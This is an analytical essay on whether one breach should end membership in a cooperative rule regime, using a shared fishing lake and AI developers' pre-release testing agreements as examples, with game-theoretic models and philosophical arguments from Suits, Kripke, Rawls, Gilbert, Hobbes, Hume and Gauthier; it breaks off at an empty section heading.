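# Should a single breach end membership in a cooperative commitment regime?

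## What is a cooperative commitment regime, and how can it answer a breach?

A cooperative commitment regime is a group whose members commit to shared rules because each gains if the others comply. Fishing communities, trading nations and industry associations have built such groups, and AI developers have begun to make similar commitments. Sooner or later a member breaks a rule, and the others have to decide how to respond. They could end its membership after that one breach, or they could respond much less or much more severely.

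The word "regime" comes from the study of international relations. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, gave the standard definition: the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the parties' expectations converge in some area. Unlike a one-off deal, a regime in his sense outlasts small shifts in power or interest, and its members give up short-term gains because they expect others to do the same for them later. This report uses a narrower, more practical sense, in which a regime is a set of shared rules, the members who have accepted them, and any arrangements for detecting and answering breaches. A breach is any failure by a member to do what a rule requires, deliberate or not. A skipper who misreads the calendar and fishes in the closed season has committed a breach, and so has a poacher, though the two may deserve different responses.

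### A fishery and a testing promise

Imagine ten boats that fish one lake. The stock cannot survive if everyone takes as much as they like, so the owners agree on a catch limit, a closed season while the fish spawn, a minimum mesh size so that young fish can escape the nets, and a duty to weigh every catch at the harbour. A warden keeps the record, and the owners meet yearly to decide what to do about anyone who has broken a rule.

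The AI example is a promise to test models before releasing them. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agreements under which its AI centre, CAISI, evaluates developers' models before the public can use them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements of this kind in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A developer that submits to testing accepts delay and scrutiny, and it gains if its rivals do not rush out dangerous models. These agreements are between a developer and the government, so they form a regime only in a loose sense. In a full regime, developers would promise one another to test, each on the understanding that the others will.

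### Why members cheat on rules they wanted

Game theorists model the temptation with the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each leniency for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The same structure appears whenever two parties can keep a bargain or cheat on it. Each cell in the table lists member A's payoff first and member B's second.

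| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. Cheating is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so two self-interested players who meet once both cheat and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Taking turns cheating each other is worse than steady cooperation, since 5 and 0 average 2.5.

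When a regime has more than two members, the gain from cheating may or may not depend on how many others cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a public goods game, in which everyone shares equally in what the contributors give up, with a commons such as a pasture open to all. In the basic public goods game, the gain from cheating stays the same however many others cooperate. On a commons, the benefit of restraint goes mostly to those who show none, so the gain from cheating grows as more members comply. The lake is a commons, so the temptation to slip out in the closed season is strongest when the other nine boats have stayed in harbour and the water is full of fish.

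Repetition changes members' calculations because they can respond in later rounds to what others do now. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith give the example of someone with a discount factor of 0.7, who will take seventy cents today in place of a dollar next period. A person's discount factor may be low because they are impatient, or because the game may end soon. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on an early experiment with the game, pointed out that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as a fixed rate of interest. A boat owner who expects to sell up next year, for example, has little reason to fear next year's penalties.

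A member who cheats a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 2. If the other side then refuses to cooperate for one period, both cheat and the offender gets 1 instead of 3. At a discount factor of 0.7, that later loss of 2 is worth only 1.4 today, so the offender still comes out ahead. A second period of refusal adds a loss worth 0.98, bringing the total to 2.38, which is more than the offender gained. In the limiting case, which game theorists call grim trigger, the refusal never ends, so a member cooperates until the first breach and never again afterwards.

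### Seven answers, from mild to severe

Refusing to cooperate is the only weapon in the bare two-player game. Real groups have more. In rough order of severity, the owners on the lake could choose any of these:

1. **No response.** Nobody noticed the breach, or the owners think it too small to bother with.
2. **Reproach.** The meeting names the boat and asks its owner to explain.
3. **A graded sanction.** The owner pays a penalty from a scale that starts small and rises with the seriousness or number of breaches.
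4. **Loss of the benefits tied to the broken rule.** An owner who used illegal nets loses access to the waters that the mesh rule protects, and keeps everything else.
5. **Suspension.** The boat loses its membership, or the benefits of it, for a limited time and with a way back. It might sit out one season.
6. **Expulsion.** The owner is out for good, and the other nine go on keeping the rules among themselves.
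7. **The end of cooperation for everyone.** The other nine drop the rules as well, and all ten boats fish as they please.

Forfeiture means losing membership for a breach, whether by a vote of the members or automatically. Reproach, fines, suspension and forfeiture are only roughly in order of severity, since a heavy fine can hurt more than a short suspension, and a reproach in front of the whole village may hurt more than a light fine.

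Graded sanctions are the main alternative to forfeiture. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found them in long-lived communities that manage shared resources, and Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applied them to a prisoner's dilemma. Each new defection brings a penalty proportional to the player's running count of defections. Once the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, cheating is the worse choice whatever the other player does. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that the penalty is 1 point for a first breach, 2 for a second and 3 for a third. Cheating a cooperator then yields 4 points the first time, 3 the second and 2 the third, while cooperating yields 3 each time. The first breach therefore still leaves the cheater better off, the second breaks even and the third leaves the cheater worse off.

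Harré argues that even a light initial penalty may deter a calculating member from a single breach, because a player who looks ahead will take into account the heavier penalties to come. Harré also suggests letting the count of breaches fade over time, so that an occasional lapse does not count against a member forever. The scheme assumes that someone keeps the count and that someone is able to collect the penalties.

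### Expelling a member is not ending the regime

In a regime with two members, expelling one ends the regime, because the other has nobody left to cooperate with. A larger group can continue after an expulsion. If ten fishing crews have agreed to a closed season, for example, nine can keep to it without the tenth. Much of the theory starts from two players, which makes it easy to assume wrongly that expulsion would end a larger regime too.

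In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Ostracism*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) model players who punish a cheat by excluding him while they go on cooperating with one another. They introduce the idea with a parable about a tribe that hunts together, where each extra hunter means more meat per person. A strong man named Uurguu skips the hunt, then argues that the tribe should forgive him because everyone else would have less to eat if they drove him away. The tribe expels him even though he is right that they will have less meat.

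Uurguu's argument is serious, because a threat that hurts those who carry it out may not be believed. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen address it by having the members punish anyone who fails to vote against a cheater. A member who fails to do so bears the penalty alone but shares the benefit of keeping the offender with the whole group. The outcast also returns after one round with a clean record, so what they call ostracism is suspension in this report's terms, and their model sustains cooperation without permanent exile.

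They do also require that a player lose more by being shut out than it gains by cheating, and that the group be able to keep outsiders away from the resource. On the lake, the second condition means that an expelled boat must stay off the water. If it can go on fishing, expulsion does little except release it from the catch limit. A voluntary testing regime for AI has a more severe version of this weakness, since a developer that loses its membership can still train and release models, now without the tests.

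Shunning also depends on members learning who cheated. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, studied communities in which a cheated person's neighbours spread word of the offender's guilt and shun the offender while continuing to cooperate with one another. This can fail because the victim may prefer to start cheating too rather than report what happened.

### Package at the door, package at the exit

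A package is a set of rules that members must accept or reject as a whole. The owners on the lake have a good reason to insist on one. Those with big boats dislike the catch limit, and those with old fine-meshed nets dislike the mesh rule, but each group accepts the rule it dislikes in order to get the other. Partial commitment would let each owner choose which rules to accept, so the two groups may never reach that bargain.

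A regime can require its members to accept its rules as a package without taking the whole package away from a member that breaks one rule. The World Trade Organization works this way. Its members joined under a "single undertaking", which required each state to accept the entire treaty, from tariffs to intellectual property, apart from a few agreements that bind only some members (WTO, 1996). *The WTO Single Undertaking as Negotiating Technique and Constitutive Metaphor* (Wolfe, 2009) describes negotiations run on the same principle, in which nothing is agreed until everything is.

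A regime can answer a breach by "outcasting", the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro's term for denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation without using force. Their account in *Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011) uses the WTO as its main example. After a ruling, the injured state may withdraw trade benefits from the offender, with the WTO's approval and in proportion to the harm. According to *Dispute Settlement*, UNCTAD's course on the procedure, the state may withdraw benefits in the same sector as the breach, in another sector under the same agreement, or under another WTO agreement. The last option is a limited form of linked enforcement, which means answering the breach of one rule by withdrawing cooperation under others. Even then, the offender remains a member and keeps its other rights and duties.

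The reverse combination is also possible. The owners could let each boat choose which rules to sign, and still expel any boat that breaks one of them. So the terms of entry do not settle the terms of exit. Even if members must accept all the rules or none when they join, we need a further premise to conclude that one breach should end membership. Perhaps a member who breaks one rule has withdrawn its consent to the rest, but that needs its own argument.

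### The question, and what it turns on

Suppose a regime has several members who adopted its rules as a package, and one of them is on record as having breached one rule, once. Should that member forfeit its membership, or should the others respond differently? The members can face this question when they write the rules or after a breach. When they write the rules, a harsh threat may look attractive, since if it works they never have to carry it out. After a breach they face Uurguu, and carrying out the threat has real drawbacks.

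The intent behind a breach and its seriousness both matter, and they do not always go together. Krasner gives the example of the regime that protects diplomats. Spies who work under diplomatic cover and agents who bug embassies break its rules, but he takes their secrecy as a sign that they are not challenging its principles. When groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the regime itself. Hiding a breach may therefore endanger a rule less than defying it openly, even if hiding it is more dishonest.

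How to answer a breach also depends heavily on what the other members can see. If the warden catches one breach in ten, a member's first recorded breach is often not their first, and a harsher response is easier to defend. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has drawn up a framework for vetting AI models before release and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but has no plans to publish the terms. A rival or journalist who suspected a company of breaking those terms could not check its conduct against them.

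The record can also contain monitoring errors, in which a compliant member is recorded as in breach or a breach goes unrecorded. Suppose the warden wrongly records a breach by each honest boat in 2 percent of seasons, independently from boat to boat and year to year. Under a rule of expulsion for one recorded breach, an honest owner has about an 18 percent chance of losing membership within ten seasons. Under a rule that ends cooperation for everyone, the regime has about an 18 percent chance of collapsing in its first season and about an 87 percent chance of collapsing within ten, even if nobody ever cheats. McGillivray and Smith note that scholars object to grim trigger for this reason.

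Expulsion may also hurt the remaining members, as Uurguu warned, or people who had no part in the breach. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because it had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. Ordinary Jordanians suffered for eight years, until King Hussein died in 1999 and the Gulf states quickly offered help to his son, although he was not expected to change much. McGillivray and Smith use the case to argue that punishment should target the responsible leader rather than the nation, so that cooperation can resume once the leader is gone. They think the same logic applies to firms. A regime of companies could then readmit a member on condition that it replace the executives who ordered the breach, which permanent expulsion rules out.

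## Does accepting rules as a package mean that one breach ends participation?

Suppose one of the ten owners on the lake takes her boat out for a night's fishing in the closed season. Someone might argue that she is now out of the regime, because she accepted the four rules on an all-or-nothing basis and has not kept all of them.

But even if she joined by accepting the rules as a package, it doesn't follow that breaking one ends her membership. The argument also needs the premise that an owner is a member only if she keeps every rule. Philosophers have come closest to defending a claim like that when writing about games.

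### Playing, winning and cheating

In *What Is a Game?* (1967), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that nobody can win a game by cheating. To win a game you must play it, and to play it you must obey its rules, so a player who breaks a rule is not playing. Philosophers of sport call this the logical incompatibility thesis. On this view, a golfer who lies about her score has not won, even if she takes home the trophy.

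Suits traced this to the way rules and goals fit together in games. Outside games, a person can often reach a goal by breaking a rule. Suits imagined a Professor Snooze, asleep beside a man-eating plant, and a colleague who runs past a "keep off the grass" sign to save him. Snooze is just as safe despite the broken rule. In golf, the goal is to get the ball into the hole in the permitted way, so a golfer who kicks it in has not reached the goal.

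If the lake's rules worked like golf's, the owners would not need to vote on expulsion. The offender would have left the regime when she put her nets in the water, and the owners could only record her departure at their yearly meeting.

But the lake case is more like the rescue. Suits (1973) argued in *The Elements of Sport* that players accept restrictions because the restrictions make the game possible. In the rest of life, people usually accept a restriction because the thing it rules out has other bad effects, as when nations forgo nuclear weapons that would win a battle more efficiently. The owners' reason is of this ordinary kind. They want fish next year and would gladly drop the closed season if the stock could survive without it, whereas a golfer would not want someone to carry the ball to the hole. An owner who breaks the closed season also gets the fish she wanted, which is why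 the other nine object.

Suits conceded that people outside games sometimes make following a rule part of their goal. Someone may want to save Snooze from a murderer without killing anyone, and may prefer failing to killing. An owner could likewise care only about a season in which everybody keeps every rule. But that would be her own aim, and the other nine owners need not share it.

### Penalties are rules too

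The thesis also conflicts with how people judge real sport. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, quotes an objection that Craig Lehman made in 1981. Many baseball fans believed that the pitcher Gaylord Perry threw the spitball, an illegal pitch. If they were right and the thesis were true, Perry would never have won a baseball game or even competed in one. Lehman thought that nobody would seriously accept this.

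Lehman's explanation was that a game can survive a few broken rules, but not too many. MacRae finds this weak, because a bank robber cannot defend himself by pointing out that most of what he did in the bank was legal. MacRae looks instead at two ways the law deals with a defective will. A court disregards an invalid will, but it punishes someone who forges one. An illegal chess move is like the invalid will because it has no standing in the game. Holding an opponent in hockey is like the forgery because it affects the play, and the referee penalises it while the game goes on. On this view, the thesis holds only for games like chess, whose rules specify every permissible move. Fishing rules, by contrast, let owners make most of their own decisions.

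MacRae also emphasises the role of officials. If a soccer player throws the ball into the opponents' goal, the game breaks down only if the referee lets the goal stand. Similarly, a night's poaching does limited damage to the regime if the owners respond, but may do much more if the warden reports it and nobody acts.

Fred D'Agostino objected, also in 1981, that the written rules only partly define a game. Players also share an understanding of how to apply the rules in practice, which he called an ethos. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, uses this idea to explain how an act can break the formal rules and still belong to the game. A soccer defender may foul an attacker who has a clear shot, reasoning that a free kick is better than a near-certain goal. The referee awards the kick, the score stands, and spectators understand that the match is still going on.

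Formalists, who define a game by its formal rules alone, have a good reply. Suits himself noticed in 1973 that some rules carry a fixed penalty. A hockey player who breaks one of these rules is still playing, and may not have played badly, since taking the penalty can be sound tactics. Suits treated such rules as extensions of the rules that define the game. In *Formalism and strategic fouls* (2017), Moore defends both formalism and deliberate fouls, arguing that formalism allows for such fouls and is neutral about whether they are morally permissible.

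The reply also applies to regimes. Suppose the owners' package includes a $200 fine for fishing in the closed season. An owner who breaks the rule and pays the fine is still taking part, because she is doing what the package requires of someone who commits that breach. If the others expelled her anyway, they would be departing from the package themselves, because they agreed to a fine. An owner who fishes in the closed season and then refuses to pay is in a worse position, since she has rejected both the closed season and the group's way of dealing with breaches.

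Accepting the rules as a package does not mean agreeing to "obey or pay". If a night's illegal catch sells for $500, an owner who pays a $200 fine is $300 ahead and may think of the fine as a licence fee. Ten owners who all thought so could destroy the stock while paying every fine on time. Philosophers of sport disagree about whether players may treat penalties as prices. *Conventional fouls* argues that the answer depends on convention. Basketball players widely accept fouls that stop the clock, while many people condemn a footballer who handles the ball to prevent a goal late in a match. Imbrišević thinks strategic fouling is a conceptual error as well as a moral one, because it violates a condition of playing at all. The owners would do well to state in the rules which penalties are prices. A charge for weighing the catch late could be one, but a fine for fishing in the closed season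 should not be.

Formalists sometimes separate constitutive rules, whose breach ends the game, from regulative rules, whose breach brings a penalty. Hemmingsen objects that this only labels the difference without explaining why a rule belongs in one group or the other. The owners would face the same problem if they declared the closed season constitutive and the mesh rule regulative. They would need a reason for the distinction, perhaps that fishing during spawning does damage no fine can repair, and their case for expulsion would depend on that reason rather than on the label.

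In *Games, Rules, and Practices* (2018), Eylon and Horowitz hold that the real rules of a game are the ones players actually follow, so a basketball player who fouls to stop the clock breaks no real rule. This lets them keep the incompatibility thesis, the claim that someone who deliberately breaks the rules is not playing. *Formalism Conventionalized* also keeps the thesis, by appealing to conventions that pick out and adapt the rules.

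On the lake, such a view would protect only some offenders. If all ten boats land 5 percent over the limit every year and nobody has ever objected, the limit they follow is higher than the written one, and expelling one owner for the excess would mean enforcing a rule the group does not have. Our poacher is not protected if the other nine really do stay in harbour. Even so, saying that she was not playing describes only that night. A chess player who makes an illegal move can take it back and continue the game, and it would take a further argument to show that an owner who stopped cooperating one day cannot start again the next.

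### How a community judges who follows its rules

Most rules of language, unlike those of games, have no referee or rulebook. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a speaker follows one rule rather than another.

His main example is a sum. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5 to be consistent with what you meant before. All your earlier sums fit both functions. You might reply that you learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction too. Citing your disposition to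 answer 125 doesn't help either. Your dispositions cover only numbers small enough for you to handle, they include your mistakes, and they concern what you *will* answer, when the sceptic asked what you *should* answer.

Kripke's Wittgenstein grants the sceptic that no fact about a person settles whether she means addition. He asks instead when other people may say that she does. According to a passage of Kripke quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), they may say so when her answers "agree with those of the community in enough cases, especially the simple ones". She can still give some wrong answers, if she seems to be using the usual procedure and has made a mistake. A teacher who hears a wrong sum corrects the child and sets another. Kripke does allow for exclusion, but the person he has in mind is "an incorrigible deviant in enough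 respects", who cannot take part in the community's life.

A single breach falls far short of that standard. We can call a person incorrigible only after trying to correct her, and "enough respects" implies a pattern of responses. If a community took a child's first wrong sum as proof that she was not adding, it could not teach anyone to add.

Many philosophers reject Kripke's reading. Weir, in *Wittgenstein on Rule Following*, sets out John McDowell's complaint that Kripke overlooks the paragraph right after the one that states the paradox. There Wittgenstein blames the paradox on the mistaken idea that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, also thinks Kripke misreads Wittgenstein, and doubts that the sceptical solution is coherent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*,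 Baker and Hacker deny that rule-following needs a community and hold that a castaway could follow rules alone, provided he acted with regularity over time.

The point about patterns survives this last criticism, because Baker and Hacker also look for regularity across many occasions. Blackburn (1984) raises a more difficult objection in *The Individual Strikes Back*, arguing that Kripke's Wittgenstein has not shown why a community can follow rules if an isolated individual cannot. If whatever seems right to the castaway is right, then whatever seems right to the community is right too. The owners face a practical version of this problem, since nine of them may agree that the tenth fished in the closed season when all nine have misread the calendar.

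Kripke's account is also limited in a way that matters more for regimes, because it concerns whether people understand a rule. People can deliberately break a rule they understand, as a poacher does when he waits for a moonless night to hunt in the closed season. The account helps explain how someone can break a rule and still count as generally following it, but it leaves open how other members should respond to a deliberate breach.

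### Choosing a code and judging an act

The owners had good reason to choose their rules as a whole. John Rawls's "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) gives a reason not to conclude from this that they should also judge compliance as a whole. Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it.

On what Rawls called the summary conception, rules are rules of thumb that sum up what has worked in past cases, and anyone may set them aside when a new case looks different. On the practice conception, rules define an activity and the moves within it. Without the rules of baseball, a man can swing a stick at a ball, but he cannot strike out. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood the game. Rawls thought promises worked in a similar way. A person who has promised cannot excuse herself merely by saying that breaking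 the promise would be slightly better overall, since the practice exists partly to take that freedom away.

He applied the same distinction to punishment. A legislator asks whether a system of punishment does enough good to be worth having, while a judge asks whether this person broke the law and what penalty the law sets. The owners are legislators when they adopt the package and judges when they meet to discuss the poacher. As judges, they should apply the penalty the package sets. They should reject both her plea that one night did no measurable harm and a colleague's argument that she must lose everything because the rules were adopted as a package.

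Rule consequentialists apply a similar two-step method to morality in general. They judge moral codes by their consequences, then judge acts by whether they follow the best code. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends a version in which the best code is the one with the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it, with some priority for the worst off. The effort of teaching a code counts against it, so a simple code can be better than a more demanding one.

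Hooker suggests imagining that about 90 percent of people accept the code, because a code designed for universal acceptance might contain no rules for dealing with people who reject it. The owners have the same problem. If they chose their four rules by imagining ten boats that always comply, they cannot infer from the merits of those rules what to do after a breach. They need to compare packages that include penalties, such as the four rules with expulsion for any breach and the same four rules with a rising fine. An honest owner would lose her membership after one false record by the warden under the first package, whereas under the second she would pay a wrongful fine about once every fifty seasons, at the error rate assumed earlier.

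A common objection to rule consequentialism is that it is rule worship, since it tells people to keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good. Part of Hooker's answer is that the best code would include a rule to prevent disasters, which can override the others. A package that ends membership for every breach makes no such exception. Suits imagined a racing driver who can avoid hitting a child on the track only by swerving off it, which disqualifies him. Automatic disqualification may be tolerable in a race, where the driver loses only a prize, but it is much harder to defend when the person expelled loses a livelihood.

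### Does a breach release the other members?

Another argument for exclusion is that once the poacher has broken the deal, the other nine may owe her nothing, which would make her a member in name only. Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, developed in *On Social Facts* (1989) and *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), is a good way to test this argument.

Gilbert's best-known example is two people out for a walk together. In her view they have jointly committed themselves to walking together as a body, which is more than having two personal intentions that happen to match. I can drop a personal decision whenever I like, but a joint commitment belongs to all its parties, so none of them can cancel it without the others' agreement unless they have some special understanding. Each owes the others conduct that fits the commitment. If one walker strides off ahead without a word,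 she wrongs her companion, who has the standing to rebuke her and to demand that she come back.

The companion's own obligation is less straightforward. In "Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?" (1993), Gilbert described the obligations of a typical agreement as simultaneous, interdependent and unconditional. Their interdependence seems to favour release, since it would be odd if I still had to turn up for a walk that you had abandoned. But if every breach cancelled the commitment automatically, anyone could escape it by breaking it, and Gilbert denies that one party can cancel alone. It would also make little sense to demand that the offender return to a commitment that no longer existed. Her claims fit together best if a serious default lets the other parties choose between holding the offender to the commitment and treating it as over. Contract and treaty law likewise tend to let the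 injured side choose whether to end the deal, and only after a serious breach.

The size of the group also matters. Ten owners make 45 pairs, and the poacher belongs to nine of them. In the other 36, neither owner has wronged the other. Her breach may weaken what the other nine owners owe her, but it gives them no complaint against each other, so they still owe it to one another to keep the closed season. If they do, she benefits too, because all ten boats can later catch the fish they spare. To withdraw cooperation from her alone, they would have to deny her something that the others could keep, such as a berth in the harbour.

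### Which rights does an offender lose?

Perhaps the breach removes a protection that the offender used to have and leaves the others' duties unchanged. Christopher Heath Wellman defends a theory of this kind in "The Rights Forfeiture Theory of Punishment" (2012). Locking someone up would normally violate her rights, but Wellman argues that punishing a wrongdoer is permissible because she has forfeited her right against it by doing wrong. Losing that right may be much less than losing membership. The theory is attractive because it explains why a court may jail a thief but not the thief's innocent brother, even if jailing the brother would deter more theft.

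It is hard to say which rights a wrongdoer loses, and for how long. A thief keeps the right to a fair trial and the right not to be beaten, and she presumably regains her right to walk the streets at some point. So a forfeiture theorist needs a schedule that matches wrongs to lost rights and lengths of time, and the idea of forfeiture alone does not supply one. Defenders can fairly answer that every theory of punishment has to say how much punishment is enough. But anyone arguing from one breach to expulsion still needs the schedule, because an owner who poaches for one night might lose that night's catch, a week of next season, or her place in the regime.

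Wellman's theory is also about what others are permitted to do to a wrongdoer. Even if the poacher has lost her right to stay, the other nine do not have to expel her.

### The missing premise

The argument from the package depends on the premise that an owner remains a member only as long as she keeps every rule. Adopting rules together does not make that true, but the owners could make it true by including a clause that any recorded breach ends membership. Each owner would then have accepted expulsion for a breach along with the other rules. The clause would be a special understanding of the kind Gilbert allows for, and it would fill in the forfeiture theorist's schedule. The owners would also have to enforce it. If they overlook breaches for twenty years and then invoke the clause against an unpopular neighbour, she can reasonably reply that it was no longer one of the rules they lived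 by.

A benefit that depends on full compliance could also support the premise. Suppose a fish disease is spreading between lakes, and a single dirty net would infect the whole stock. If nine boats disinfected their nets and one did not, they would be no better off than if all ten had been careless. The owners would have a strong reason to keep anyone careless off the water, though expelling someone after an infection could protect only against the next one. A single breach of a catch limit or closed season usually does less harm, since one night's poaching leaves a lake only slightly worse off.

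Without a clause or a benefit of that kind, the case for expelling a first offender must rest on what the breach shows about her or on what the threat of expulsion achieves. Hobbes relied on the first ground when he argued that only a society in error would take in a covenant-breaker. The owners cannot settle these questions of character and incentives by pointing out that she signed all four rules at once.

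## What does one breach show about the member who committed it?

The nine owners may want to expel the poacher because of what she might do next. On this argument, her night on the lake shows that she is the kind of person who fishes in the closed season, so they should expect her to do it again. The strength of the argument depends on how much they can infer about her from a single act.

### Hobbes's Foole

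In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to keep covenants when it benefits him and break them when it doesn't. The Foole is hardest to answer when the other party has already done its part, because he can then only lose by doing his. Hobbes replies that in a state of war nobody survives without allies. A man who breaks his covenant "and consequently declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so" can join a society, or stay in one, only if its members misjudge him, and he would be unwise to rely on that for his survival.

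So Hobbes excludes the Foole for holding a principle, and the breach matters because it reveals that principle. Later in the chapter, he allows that someone can commit "one or a few unjust actions" and still count as righteous, if they came from a burst of passion or a mistake about things or persons. Not every breach declares such a principle, then, though the word "consequently" might suggest that it does. Hobbes also says that people ought to pardon offenders who repent and give some security for the future. He would cast out, among others, the man too stubborn to be corrected. An owner who misread the calendar, or who went out in a rage after a quarrel at the harbour, is therefore not a Foole.

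Scholars disagree about which Fool Hobbes had in mind. *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (Robson 2015) distinguishes an overt Fool, who announces that he will break deals when it suits him, from a covert one, who keeps this to himself. Kinch Hoekstra thinks Hobbes was answering the overt Fool, while Peter Hayes thinks only the covert one is worth arguing against. Robson also focuses on the covert Fool, since announcing such a policy would be very imprudent. The covert Fool is the harder case for a regime too, because the other members have to infer his policy from whatever breaches come to light. Robson quotes a relevant objection from Gregory Kavka, that breaking the covenant seems reasonable if discovery is unlikely enough and the gain is large enough.

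In *Of the Obligation of Promises*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they helped one another, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. A promise can solve this problem because the person who makes it accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure". Read literally, that penalty covers every breach, but a few lines later Hume applies it to someone who *refuses* to do what he promised. A farmer who can't help because he broke his leg that morning hasn't refused.

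### When a reputation is enough

Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, built a game to find out when warnings like these would deter a Foole. In each round, members of a community meet in pairs. Each can perform, double-cross the other, or boycott, which means declining to make a deal at all. With the numbers Vanderschraaf used in simulations, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

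| | B performs | B double-crosses | B boycotts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A performs** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A double-crosses** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A boycotts** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The option to boycott makes cheats easier to identify. Vanderschraaf borrows Kavka's distinction between offensive violations, where someone breaks a covenant that the other party is keeping, and defensive ones, where someone holds back because she expects the other party to cheat. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two can look identical to a bystander. In the Covenant Game, members protect themselves and punish others by boycotting, so any double-cross is offensive. Real regimes can copy this by giving members an approved way to withhold cooperation. If an owner who suspects her neighbour of poaching may complain to the meeting but may not poach in return, defensive violations will not be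 mixed with offensive ones in the warden's record.

Under what Vanderschraaf calls the Humean strategy, everyone begins the game innocent, and members perform with innocent partners and boycott guilty ones. A member becomes permanently guilty if she fails to perform with an innocent partner or makes a deal with a guilty one, even if she keeps the deal.

Suppose members find a partner in every round and everybody learns at once who is guilty. A member who double-crosses a partner gets 2 now and nothing afterwards, while an honest member gets 1 in every round. Honesty is then better for anyone with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If members find a partner in only half the rounds, the threshold rises to 0.75, because a member who is expelled loses less.

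Hidden violations also raise the threshold discount factor. If members have a partner in every round but the community hears of an offence only half the time, the threshold is about 0.67. If it hears of one offence in ten, the threshold is about 0.91, and if it never hears of offences, no discount factor is high enough. In this version of the game, even the victim keeps dealing with an undiscovered cheat, because a victim who boycotted the cheat alone could look guilty to everyone else.

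These results assume a reliable public announcement of who is guilty. Vanderschraaf also simulated a community that had only gossip. Players wandered around a grid, and when two made a deal, they swapped blacklists. Half were Humeans and half were Fooles. When the Fooles cheated every time and kept truthful blacklists, the Humeans did far better, as Gaylord and D'Andria had found in 1998. Vanderschraaf then had the Fooles cheat only a third of the time and falsely blacklist their victims. This time the Fooles did better on average throughout the 500 rounds, while Humeans who believed the lists shunned innocent people. In another run, with three Humeans to every Foole, the Humeans fell behind at first but later overtook the Fooles.

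A member's bad reputation is only as informative as the process that produced it. If a rival who may have been on the water himself that night accuses the poacher, the owners learn much less than if the warden had photographed her boat.

### Can members see what someone is like?

Hobbes and Hume both try to show that keeping a covenant is in our interest once we count the future. David Gauthier wanted more than that, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most in each situation. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair bargain even when cheating would benefit her more, so long as she expects the other side to keep it too. In Gauthier's view, people who keep their word only to protect their reputation are still straightforward maximisers, because they show no real constraint.

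Constraint can still benefit a person, since people offer bargains to those who will keep them. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, works through the simplest case, in which everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Constrained maximisers cooperate with one another and refuse to be exploited, so a person choosing a disposition does at least as well by choosing constraint.

Gauthier called people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), a constrained member gains 2 whenever she and another constrained member recognise each other, and a cheat gains 4 whenever he fools one of them. If nine in ten members are constrained, they do better than cheats only if they recognise one another slightly more than twice as often as cheats fool them. Franssen (1994), in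 *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this model to allow for accidental exploitation but still judged Gauthier's argument defective. In Franssen's view, it may work only for a single rational person entering a population of simple rule-followers, and so not for a group whose members all choose strategically.

Gauthier's account offers some support for a one-breach rule. A constrained maximiser does not cheat a partner she expects to cooperate, so one deliberate offensive breach would prove that the offender is not one. But the owners would have to know that the breach was deliberate and that the offender expected the others to comply. They would also have to assume that dispositions stay fixed. Zenzinger points out that Gauthier needs this assumption anyway, because cooperation would unravel if people could change their disposition after others had committed themselves. If dispositions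 can change, both a breach and a clean record are weaker evidence of how a member will act next year.

### How far one breach should move the others

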